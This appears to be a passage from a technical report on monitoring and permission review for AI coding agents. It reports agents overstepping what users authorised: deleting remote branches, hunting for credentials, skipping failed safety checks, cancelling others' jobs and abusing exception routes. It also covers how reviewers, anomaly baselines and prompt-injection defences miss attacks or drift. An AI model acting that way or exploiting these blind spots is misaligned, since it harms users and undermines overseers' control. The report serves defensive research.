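A request for more privileges than the task needs is a stronger sign, because it is judged against the task itself. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An agent may do this innocently if it cannot find a narrower role, or if it copies a setup guide that uses the broad one for convenience. The extra access is equally dangerous either way, and the agent can usually ask for less.

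Sometimes the stated purpose does not match the command. For example, an agent might describe the password upload as a check of the settings. A mismatch can also be harmless, such as when an agent leaves out a minor step in a long command. A monitor needs the agent's explanation to notice a mismatch, but Anthropic removes it before the reviewer model judges a request, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes an automated reviewer in Codex that does receive the agent's visible messages. This reviewer can compare the explanation with the command, but a persuasive explanation might also mislead it.

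A burst of requests could come from an attempt to wear out the person approving them, but also from several agents working at once or a user who has ordered changes to hundreds of files. Counting requests can miss the most destructive cases, because one command may affect many things. For example, Anthropic's reviewer model stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. A monitor should therefore track how often requests arrive and estimate how much each one would affect.

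Developers often intend agents to retry after a denial. A refused Codex agent is instructed to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. A retry is more suspicious if the agent pursues the same outcome by another route, which OpenAI's instructions forbid. Agents can also try another route after an ordinary failure. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

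In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents break rules in realistic work settings, agents most often broke rules by using an exception procedure after the normal route was blocked. They did this in 52 of 178 closely examined runs. In one of them, the agent noted that the exception was meant for payments a bank had returned, then used it in violation of the rule. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule, so this kind of retry can come from overreach as well as manipulation.

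OpenAI designed its reviewer to block searches for credentials, among other actions. Some of these searches are harmless. A program may need to read its own access token from a settings file, and Anthropic makes an exception for standard login procedures. A search is much more suspicious if the agent looks for credentials that nobody gave it for the task.

### Five incidents from Anthropic's log

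Anthropic describes five actions, adapted from its internal incident log, that its reviewer model should block. Its reasons for blocking them and its groups of block rules indicate which references each action violates. Anthropic does not report how often agents made similar requests, so the last column is an estimate.

| What the agent did | Departure from what the user authorised | Policy violated | Would it look statistically unusual? |
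|---|---|---|---|
| Issued a bulk deletion of remote branches when told to "clean up old branches" | The user may have meant only local branches | Irreversible destruction | Possibly, because of the number and location |
| Searched settings for other access tokens after a login error | The user had not authorised other credentials | Searching for usable credentials | Probably, as a series of searches |
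| Tried to delete the job with the most similar name when told to "cancel my job" | The user had not identified that job | Changing jobs the agent did not create, if it was someone else's | Probably not |
| Tried to post a script as a code snippet on an outside service for debugging | The user had not agreed to share it outside | Sending data to a service the user never specified | Only if the developer rarely shares snippets |
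| Repeated a failed deployment with the safety check switched off | Permission to deploy does not include permission to skip the check | Skipping safeguards on shared infrastructure | Perhaps not, since only one option changed |

All five examples exceed what the user authorised. They also fit the policy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate what its reviewer blocks. Rarity would identify them less reliably. The credential search would probably stand out as a collective anomaly, since reading one settings file is ordinary work. The deployment is closer to a contextual anomaly, because some teams may routinely skip a slow check, but skipping it immediately after it has failed is different.

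None of the descriptions involves an attacker, but the task test would give the same result if planted instructions had caused the same requests.

The guessed job name is the hardest of the five to judge from the command alone. Cancelling a job is routine, the user asked for it, and the name is plausible. The command does not show who owns the job, which is what matters. Anthropic's reviewer model does not receive the results of the agent's search, so it cannot distinguish a name the agent found from one it invented. The agent may even have picked the right job, and the same command would be authorised if the agent asked and the user confirmed the name.

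## How does a monitor learn what is normal for an agent?

Rarity would have identified the incidents in Anthropic's log less reliably than task mismatch, but using it does not require anyone to write down in advance what the agent may do. Software can instead learn a baseline from past requests. A baseline is a record or statistical model of an agent's normal requests, and the monitor compares new requests against it.

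To build a baseline of an agent's normal requests, the operator logs the requests and the decisions on them, turns each request into features that software can count or compare, and fits the baseline to those features. The monitor then scores how unusual each new request is and flags any whose score exceeds a threshold. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, describes a similar sequence for ordinary software logs, which splits the log into sessions, encodes each one and computes a score.

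Profiling normal behaviour to detect intrusions is much older than AI agents. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed keeping a statistical profile of how each user normally uses a computer and reporting departures from it, on the assumption that break-ins involve abnormal use. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and defined normal behaviour by which calls tend to occur close together. In early experiments, this definition stayed stable for standard Unix programs, and departures from it revealed several common intrusions through the programs sendmail and lpr. An agent's tool calls are similar to system calls, but unlike a mail program, an agent may do different jobs from day to day.

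### What to log

An ordinary security log shows that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to reach the network. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, points out that defenders must still work out why the agent acted and what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of external tool servers, and each connection that the network controls allow or block.

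Analysts use these logs when security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual. A separate AI agent reads the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and any network block, and passes its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or serious enough to escalate. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools people use and how often the network sandbox interrupts them. OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts the process handles or how often the analysis is wrong.

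The same logs could supply a baseline. The prompts are particularly useful because, when an agent makes a rare request, they show whether the user asked for it. But storing prompts means storing whatever employees typed, possibly including passwords.

### Choosing the features

For the password upload, the features might be the tool, the file, the destination, the preceding step (reading a web page) and the time of day. If the monitor records only the tool, sending a report to a colleague looks the same as sending passwords to a stranger. But nearly every request is new to a monitor that records every detail, because agents rarely repeat a long command exactly.

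*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much the content of tool calls helps in detecting attacks. The main data set contained 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the tool calls' arguments, the tools' responses or both. Zavrak reports results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector limited to tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached 0.64. The same type of detector reached 0.92 when given a numerical representation of the text's meaning, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975.

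These attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged, so a company that withholds arguments from its monitor for privacy reasons loses most of the signal. Even with the content, one of Zavrak's detectors caught only 21 of 57 sessions where the attacker had changed only the arguments, such as by swapping one file path for another. It caught 87% of those where the attacker had changed the responses too. This is discouraging for approval monitoring, because a monitor that judges a call before it runs has the arguments but not yet the response.

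### Scoring a request by its surprise

A common score is the surprise of a request, the negative logarithm of its probability in its context:

surprise = −log₂ P(request | context)

With a base-2 logarithm, this quantity is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the request is half as likely. Statisticians also call it surprisal. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) treats a large surprisal as a sign of a potential anomaly, then estimates how often values that large occur.

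Suppose a monitor sorts requests into six kinds and has a log of 1,000 past requests. Of these, 600 were for running tests and one was for an upload, which the agent requested just after building a release of the program.

| New request | Matching past requests | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests, ignoring the previous step | 600 of 1,000 | 0.7 bits |
| Upload, ignoring the previous step | 1 of 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
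| Upload after building a release | 1 of 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Upload after reading a web page | 0 of 250 | Infinite |

An infinite score for everything new would be useless, so a monitor has to correct the counts. A simple correction adds one to the count for each kind of request. The upload after a web page then has a probability of 1 in 256, which gives a score of 8 bits, and the upload after a release build has a probability of 2 in 26, which gives 3.7 bits. The same command is therefore about 20 times less likely after a web page than after a release build.

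Suppose the developer asks the agent to deploy the program for the first time. Deployment is one of the six kinds, but the log contains no deployments. If the monitor ignores the previous step, the corrected probability is 1 in 1,006, or 10 bits. A malicious upload scores only 9 bits under the same correction, because the log contains one earlier upload. Any threshold that catches the upload also flags the deployment the developer asked for.

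A request's surprise score is the sum of the contributions from its features, as long as each contribution is calculated given the features before it. For example, if one upload in 32 goes to an unfamiliar address, such an address adds 5 bits to the score for uploading. An analyst can then see which feature made the request unusual.

Counting works only while there are few combinations of features. Once file names and destinations matter, most combinations never occur in the log, and a model has to estimate their probability. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a model of this kind, used to detect employees who misuse their access. It was trained on written records of harmless users' days in a simulated organisation, and it scores a new record by the average surprise of its tokens, or word fragments. One suspicious line in a long,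 ordinary day raises that average only slightly. A monitor that scores each approval request separately avoids some of this dilution. The records also contain calendar and personality details, so a high score may not come from anything the person did.

### Setting the threshold

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, gives an example threshold for a medical assistant that answers questions about drug interactions. The baseline gives a 96% probability to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident answer that cites no sources and doesn't refer the user to anyone. The confident answer's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 3.2 nats (about 4.6 bits). The threshold is 2.5 nats, so the monitor flags any class of answer with a probability below about 8%.

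An operator can also set the threshold from the false positive rate they can tolerate. To flag 1% of harmless requests, the operator scores a set of past requests that people have checked and puts the threshold just above the lowest 99% of the scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this method to whole agent runs. It explains that testers must leave each run out of the baseline while scoring it, because a run that contributed to the average will look closer to normal than it should. The false positive rate will hold only while new work resembles the work used to set the threshold.

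### Learning the order of steps with TraceAegis

The previous step captures short habits, but many tasks have a longer structure. TraceAegis, the monitor that Liu and colleagues tested on a clinic's agent, learns this structure from past runs that its operators consider normal.

TraceAegis first arranges the agent's tools into levels by where they occur in those runs. In the clinic, the symptom lookup and the analysis of the description each have their own level. The agent consults orthopaedics before psychiatry in some runs and after it in others, so TraceAegis puts the departments together on a third level and ignores their order. It then splits each run into short units with one tool from each level. The run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

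Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, linking an action to the conditions that led to it. If the agent sent a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics in one run and a patient with arm pain there in another, the model merges the two cases into one rule that lists both symptoms.

A new run has to pass two checks. TraceAegis flags the run if any of its units never occurred in the past runs. If every unit has occurred before, a language model compares the conditions with the rules. It matches by meaning, so "chest discomfort" can satisfy a rule about chest pain. Unlike a surprise score, the first check treats a common sequence the same as one that occurred only once.

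Liu and colleagues built test data for the clinic agent and for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each set had 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used a malicious sequence that was not among the normal ones, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half used a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a request for an audit service to the equipment division.

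The paper compares TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without it. The results shown here are for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, so the rates here are derived from its precision, recall and accuracy figures, on about 300 harmless test runs per agent.

| Agent | Monitor | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
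| Clinic | TraceAegis | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% |
| Procurement | TraceAegis | 93% | 7% |
| Procurement | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 76% | 4% |

TraceAegis caught more abnormal runs in both settings, but it also raised more false alarms for procurement. It helped most with procurement runs that followed familiar sequences, where it caught 130 of 150 abnormal runs, against 84 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Its results depended heavily on which language model it used. The paper's figures imply that it flagged about 36% of harmless clinic runs when it used the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

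Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before testing the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the agent's path, but the paper does not report how many normal runs it flagged in this trial.

These results are good evidence that order and content can reveal a manipulated agent when its work follows a fixed procedure, but much weaker evidence for a general coding agent, which may approach every task differently. The comparison also leaves out other anomaly detectors.

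### Sequence detectors for more varied work

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared TraceAegis with the detector it introduces, also called Skynet, on ATBench, a varied collection of agent runs. TraceAegis caught 35% of the unsafe runs and flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones, while Skynet caught 83% and flagged 0.9%.

Skynet represents a run as a graph whose points are steps and whose links show order, delegation, messages and data flow. It learns only from harmless runs. For each one, the training software makes harmless variations, for example by swapping two independent steps. It also makes damaged copies that each break one regularity, such as where a step gets its data. The detector learns to place the variations close to the original and the damaged copies far away. It then groups the harmless runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest cluster.

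The clusters account for the very different ways an agent can work normally. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a single reference point. Recall fell from 95% to 66% at the same false positive rate, perhaps because an average over all tasks doesn't describe any of them well.

In the main test, which used the same data, Skynet caught 89% of 808 abnormal runs from three collections. It did worse on the attack most relevant to this report, catching 57 of the 77 runs (74%) in which the agent had read planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs closely resemble harmless ones, and they recommend adding content checks.

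Even these figures may be too favourable. The harmless runs came from simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while most of the abnormal runs came from collections with other tasks, so Skynet may have learned partly to recognise an unfamiliar collection. Zavrak tested a graph-based detector on the same 497 unsafe ATBench runs but compared them with harmless runs from ATBench itself. That detector caught only 64% of the unsafe runs and flagged 26% of the harmless ones. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the source of the harmless runs may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer should ask for false-alarm rates measured on the agents the monitor will guard.

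Zavrak compared a detector limited to tool names and similar details with one that received the content. The limited detector scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.64 when the test contained only new tasks, because it had largely memorised which tools belonged to which task. The detector that received the content fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89.

Timing also determines whether a detector is useful for approvals. Zavrak's detector needs a finished session, so it suits audits and investigations. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a trained verifier that stops the agent before its next step when it detects an anomaly. Skynet can rescore a run after every step, which took about a tenth of a second on average at the slowest point measured. However, its recall figures are for whole runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds for a small specialised model,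 compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for language models acting as judges. People would hardly notice either delay on a single request, but the language models would add several minutes if an agent made hundreds of calls.

### When the agent's work changes

When agents do varied work, each task or role may need its own baseline. The monitor would then keep one record of customer exports for an agent that prepares mailings and another for an agent that repairs crashes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes baselines that depend on the class of scenario and on what the agent has accumulated so far. Testers would run the same scenario repeatedly to learn how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong.

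Dividing the history leaves less data for each baseline. In the earlier example, a kind of request the agent had never made scored 10 bits against a log of 1,000 requests. Against a log of 50 requests for one task, it would score only 5.8 bits, because such a short log is weak evidence that the request is rare. The operator would have to set a different threshold for each baseline.

A new agent has no history. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected a program's normal behaviour by running it in as many normal ways as possible and by recording it during real use. Both methods would also work for agents. Rehearsed tasks can provide a baseline before an agent starts work, but they will miss some of what users ask for. Records of real use are more representative, but they may already include an attack.

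New tools also change the pattern. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a defence that compares an outside tool server's recent behaviour with an earlier period and has a language model rate the change from 1 to 5. The model is instructed that new internet domains or a different number of tools can be harmless, and that it should give a high rating only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This should prevent many false alarms after ordinary updates, but the check depends on the description, which a malicious supplier can write to match the tool's behaviour.

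An update to the agent's model can suddenly change its behaviour. The new version might search files with a different command or run tests before editing instead of afterwards, and a monitor would flag both changes even though nobody had manipulated the agent. The operator could run a fixed set of tasks with the new version before releasing it and build a new baseline from the results. Without this step, many false alarms after an update could hide a real attack.

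### A baseline that absorbs bad behaviour

An operator can keep a baseline current by adding recent requests automatically, but this also adds any bad behaviour that went undetected. If a manipulated agent sends out a small file every day, the uploads gradually become part of the baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this weakness in network monitoring, where statistical baselines catch sudden changes but may become less sensitive to persistent abnormal behaviour.

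Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually moved from mostly safe tools to mostly riskier ones without breaking a fixed rule. One monitor compared the agent's last 30 steps with its accumulated history. Its score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the 300-step run as the history filled with the new behaviour. Fernandez's alternative compared the agent with a fixed snapshot of its first 50 steps, and this score kept rising as the agent drifted.

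The simulation supports freezing a baseline, but less strongly than the paper suggests. The frozen monitor's final score was only 0.217, lower than the other monitor's score even after the latter had declined, though the two scores combine different measurements and are not directly comparable. With a threshold of 0.20, the frozen monitor raised an alarm 206 steps after the change began. It scored much higher than the other monitor in a scenario where the agent delegated work through longer and longer chains, but this was because only the frozen monitor measured chain length, not because its baseline was frozen.

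A frozen baseline also becomes outdated as the agent's legitimate behaviour changes, and every such change then counts as a departure. One compromise is to keep the original snapshot for comparison and add new behaviour to the working baseline only after someone has reviewed it. A logged approval is not enough evidence of review, because people who approve by reflex would add bad examples. The security team's verdicts on past alerts would be better evidence, but they cover only requests that already looked unusual.

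Removing a bad example can also be difficult. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned between tools, so a single malicious run among the normal ones could make that run's sequence acceptable from then on. The operator would have to delete the run and rebuild the structure from the rest.

Nobody has a standard test for how well a monitor resists this slow contamination. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions. A monitor that performs very well on separate runs may therefore still learn to treat a patient attacker's behaviour as normal.

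## How many bad requests do reviewer models catch?

Published miss rates for the reviewer models in commercial coding agents range from 0.7% to 93%, and both extremes come from tests of OpenAI's Codex. Most of the spread comes from differences in the test requests. Reviewer models usually catch about nine in ten bad requests when the danger is visible in the command, such as an upload of passwords to an unknown address. They miss most bad requests when the command looks ordinary and is wrong only because it goes beyond what the user meant to allow.

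### The developers' own figures

When Anthropic launched auto mode, its reviewer model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. A fast filter checked each call, and a slower stage reasoned about any call the filter flagged before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of calls.

| Test set | Calls | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
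| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts | 1,000 | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous calls that the filter had stopped.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate amounts to about 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic tuned the fast filter on this same test set and included only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer model would probably also find harder to catch.

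The synthetic thefts include uploads of sensitive data and pushes of code to untrusted repositories, many of them disguised. The lower miss rate is unsurprising because sending secrets to a stranger is almost always wrong, so the reviewer model seldom has to work out whether the user agreed to it.

OpenAI also used synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Its reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 99.3% figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside addresses. Across all their attack categories, which also include destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer's recall is 90.2%.

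According to the footnote, the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed, so some of these misses may be labelling errors. But this means the reviewer's own developers are deciding which errors count after they have seen the results. The post doesn't give a sample size for either figure.

OpenAI also reports 96.1% recall on the hard part of MonitoringBench, a benchmark made of whole agent runs. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it. The reviewer therefore has several chances per run, so this figure is not comparable with recall on single requests.

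### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

Anthropic examined cases where its reviewer model had let dangerous actions through. In most of them, the model had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, it treated the instruction "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for similar ones later. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

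Making the model better at spotting danger would do little to reduce these errors. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how well models read consent, by keeping the action fixed and changing only the authorisation. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The permission is valid in two of them and invalid in the other two, for instance because someone has withdrawn it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the cases wrong. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

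Two of the eight reviewer set-ups made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. One used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the other used gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. Qwen3Guard performed worst, approving 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It classifies content as safe or unsafe, so a refund counts as safe even if nobody authorised it.

A larger test used 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, with the software itself determining the right answer to each. Qwen3.5-27B approved only 1 of 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of 767 permitted ones. The other model with a perfect score on the smaller test did worse, wrongly approving 12 requests and wrongly refusing 174. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

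A good model can therefore interpret permissions almost perfectly when given the policy and the evidence. Jing and colleagues did not test the reviewer of any commercial coding agent, and their cases are much tidier than a real session. Even a good model can infer little about what is permitted from a remark like "clean up the PR".

The reviewer also needs to see the evidence. Another benchmark, *Same Action, Different Justification*, also uses matched pairs of identical actions. In that benchmark, three models that received only the tool's name, target and parameters scored near zero on cases that depended on how much authority someone had delegated.

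Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can reach perfect recall by accident. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its decision in a structured form with supporting evidence. The software often could not read the answer, and blocked the operation whenever this happened. In one run, no forbidden operation got through, but 58 of the 80 blocks came from unreadable answers and only 22 from real refusals. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the model to keep to the format, 71 lawful operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones did. Readers could miss a fault like this if a paper reported recall without a false positive rate.

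Adding another reviewer has a similar drawback. When gpt-oss-safeguard checked every request that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught the one wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests.

### Why an independent test found that auto mode missed 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine maintenance requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete old branches and stored files. Most of the requests have a clear aim but don't fully specify which jobs or files the agent may touch. An answer key lists the permitted targets for each request.

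The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets outside the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, which is the 81%, a share of actions and not of the 128 scenarios. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. The whole system made little difference to how often the agent completed tasks safely, which was 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

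Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the reviewer model never received. Auto mode does not review file edits in the project folder, where this test kept its records of jobs and stored files. When the agent could not find the usual command, it edited those records directly, which accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. The reviewer model still allowed 64 of the 91 actions it did receive, or 70%, so the unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the difference. They would matter more to teams that manage live systems through files in the project than to teams whose projects contain only source code.

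The actions in AmPermBench were also harder to judge than Anthropic's 52 cases, which were dangerous enough for somebody to notice. Permitted and forbidden targets appear together in AmPermBench, and the command to cancel the user's job looks just like the command to cancel a colleague's. The reviewer model was somewhat better at stopping commands in tasks with many possible targets, perhaps because bulk operations look risky, although the mix of tasks explains some of the difference.

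The answer key is probably the largest part of the explanation. Ji and colleagues present its labels as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions their agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user never mentions ownership.

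A careful colleague might have approved that deletion too. But Anthropic's rule treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so an unclear request is a reason to refuse. These are therefore real misses, but they are poor evidence of how the reviewer handles a clear violation.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits in full, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to a named user and project. They reran each product's reviewer on the same recorded actions. The first two columns of percentages come from the original runs, and the last two from the reruns.

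| Product and reviewer model | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked | Allowed with limits stated | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex 0.164.0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1, Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

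Without the added sentence, none of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The numbers also vary between passes. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 on three passes over the same 24 actions.

Both kinds of error fell when the limits were stated. This is unusual, because making a reviewer stricter normally reduces one kind and increases the other. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Users will leave things out, so 8% to 26% is a best case.

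A more powerful reviewer model did not have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the standard model missed 77 on the same pass. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but it had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

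The remaining errors had different causes. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. Anthropic's reviewer tended to identify the danger but misjudge consent, whereas Codex's reviewer approved these 16 actions despite rating their authorisation low. The cases in OpenAI's footnote that were "not serious enough" may reflect the same pattern.

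Reviewers also missed bad requests because they lacked facts, such as who owned a job, that may appear only in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues built a common reviewing procedure and ran it with nine models. When the procedure included the limits but no tool outputs, it missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. Adding tool outputs reduced this to 4%. Neither Claude Code nor Qwen Code passes those outputs to its reviewer. Anthropic withholds them to keep planted instructions from reaching its reviewer, and found that adding them, together with the agent's own messages, made the reviewer worse on the overeager test set. Outputs may help only when the model already has information on which facts to look for.

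Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

### Harm that the command does not reveal

Reviewer models, like people, have difficulty judging a command such as `python3 setup.py` because it does not show what it will do, however clear the user's limits are. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm gets through as a result in *Shall We Approve?*.

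One test of auto mode used 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Anthropic's reviewer model, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, was the agent. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without any approval step, though the latter figure came from a different agent program. Because the reviewer model was replaced, these results measure auto mode's design and not the reviewer Anthropic ships.

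A more suspicious reviewer would also block more harmless tasks, because dangerous tasks and their harmless twins look identical to it. Wu and colleagues' own reviewer, given the whole conversation but no information about the command's effects, blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace first and gave the reviewer a short report of what had changed. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins.

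On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the gap between auto mode and no approval step was also small. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with the modified auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. About 40% of SABER's tasks involve planted instructions, and the rest involve mistakes by the agent or requests that are dangerous in themselves.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get particular requests past the reviewer, which nobody was doing in the ambiguous maintenance tasks or the tasks with harmful tools. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, it inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and looked for ones that auto mode would allow. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer model, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

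Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. The 7% is probably slightly too low, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the repairs. Anthropic's post does not give the number of attacks, the product version or who paid for the pilot.

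Anthropic did commission the other outside test, from the company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which were kept secret from Anthropic, ten times each against Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest versions on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
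|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole but very weak evidence of how well its reviewer model works. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The agents resisted nearly every attack themselves, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Yang and colleagues had the same problem. They also ran 244 prompt injection cases on each of their three products, but every out-of-scope action they recorded came from the maintenance tasks.

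The Codex result is more informative about approval, because its agent was fooled more often. Successful attacks fell from 137 in 720 to 42, a drop of about 70%. The sandbox may account for part of that drop, since the setting without a reviewer also removes the sandbox. The attack success rate is also different from a miss rate, because it counts every attempt, including those in which the agent ignored the planted text and never made a bad request.

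The comparison between the two companies needs some caution. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model that it left out of the results. It also gave both products the same browser tool instead of the companies' own tools, which may have additional safeguards. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench*, an academic benchmark by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), used an agent that follows planted instructions much more readily. It ran six coding products with the model GLM-5.2 as the agent. In the two tasks that tested approval, planted maintenance notes presented harmful steps, such as uploading access tokens or deleting backups, as a necessary part of the job. Attackers achieved 95.6% of their aims when the products approved everything automatically, and 29.2% when a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B,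 reviewed the permission requests. The share of legitimate work completed also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%.

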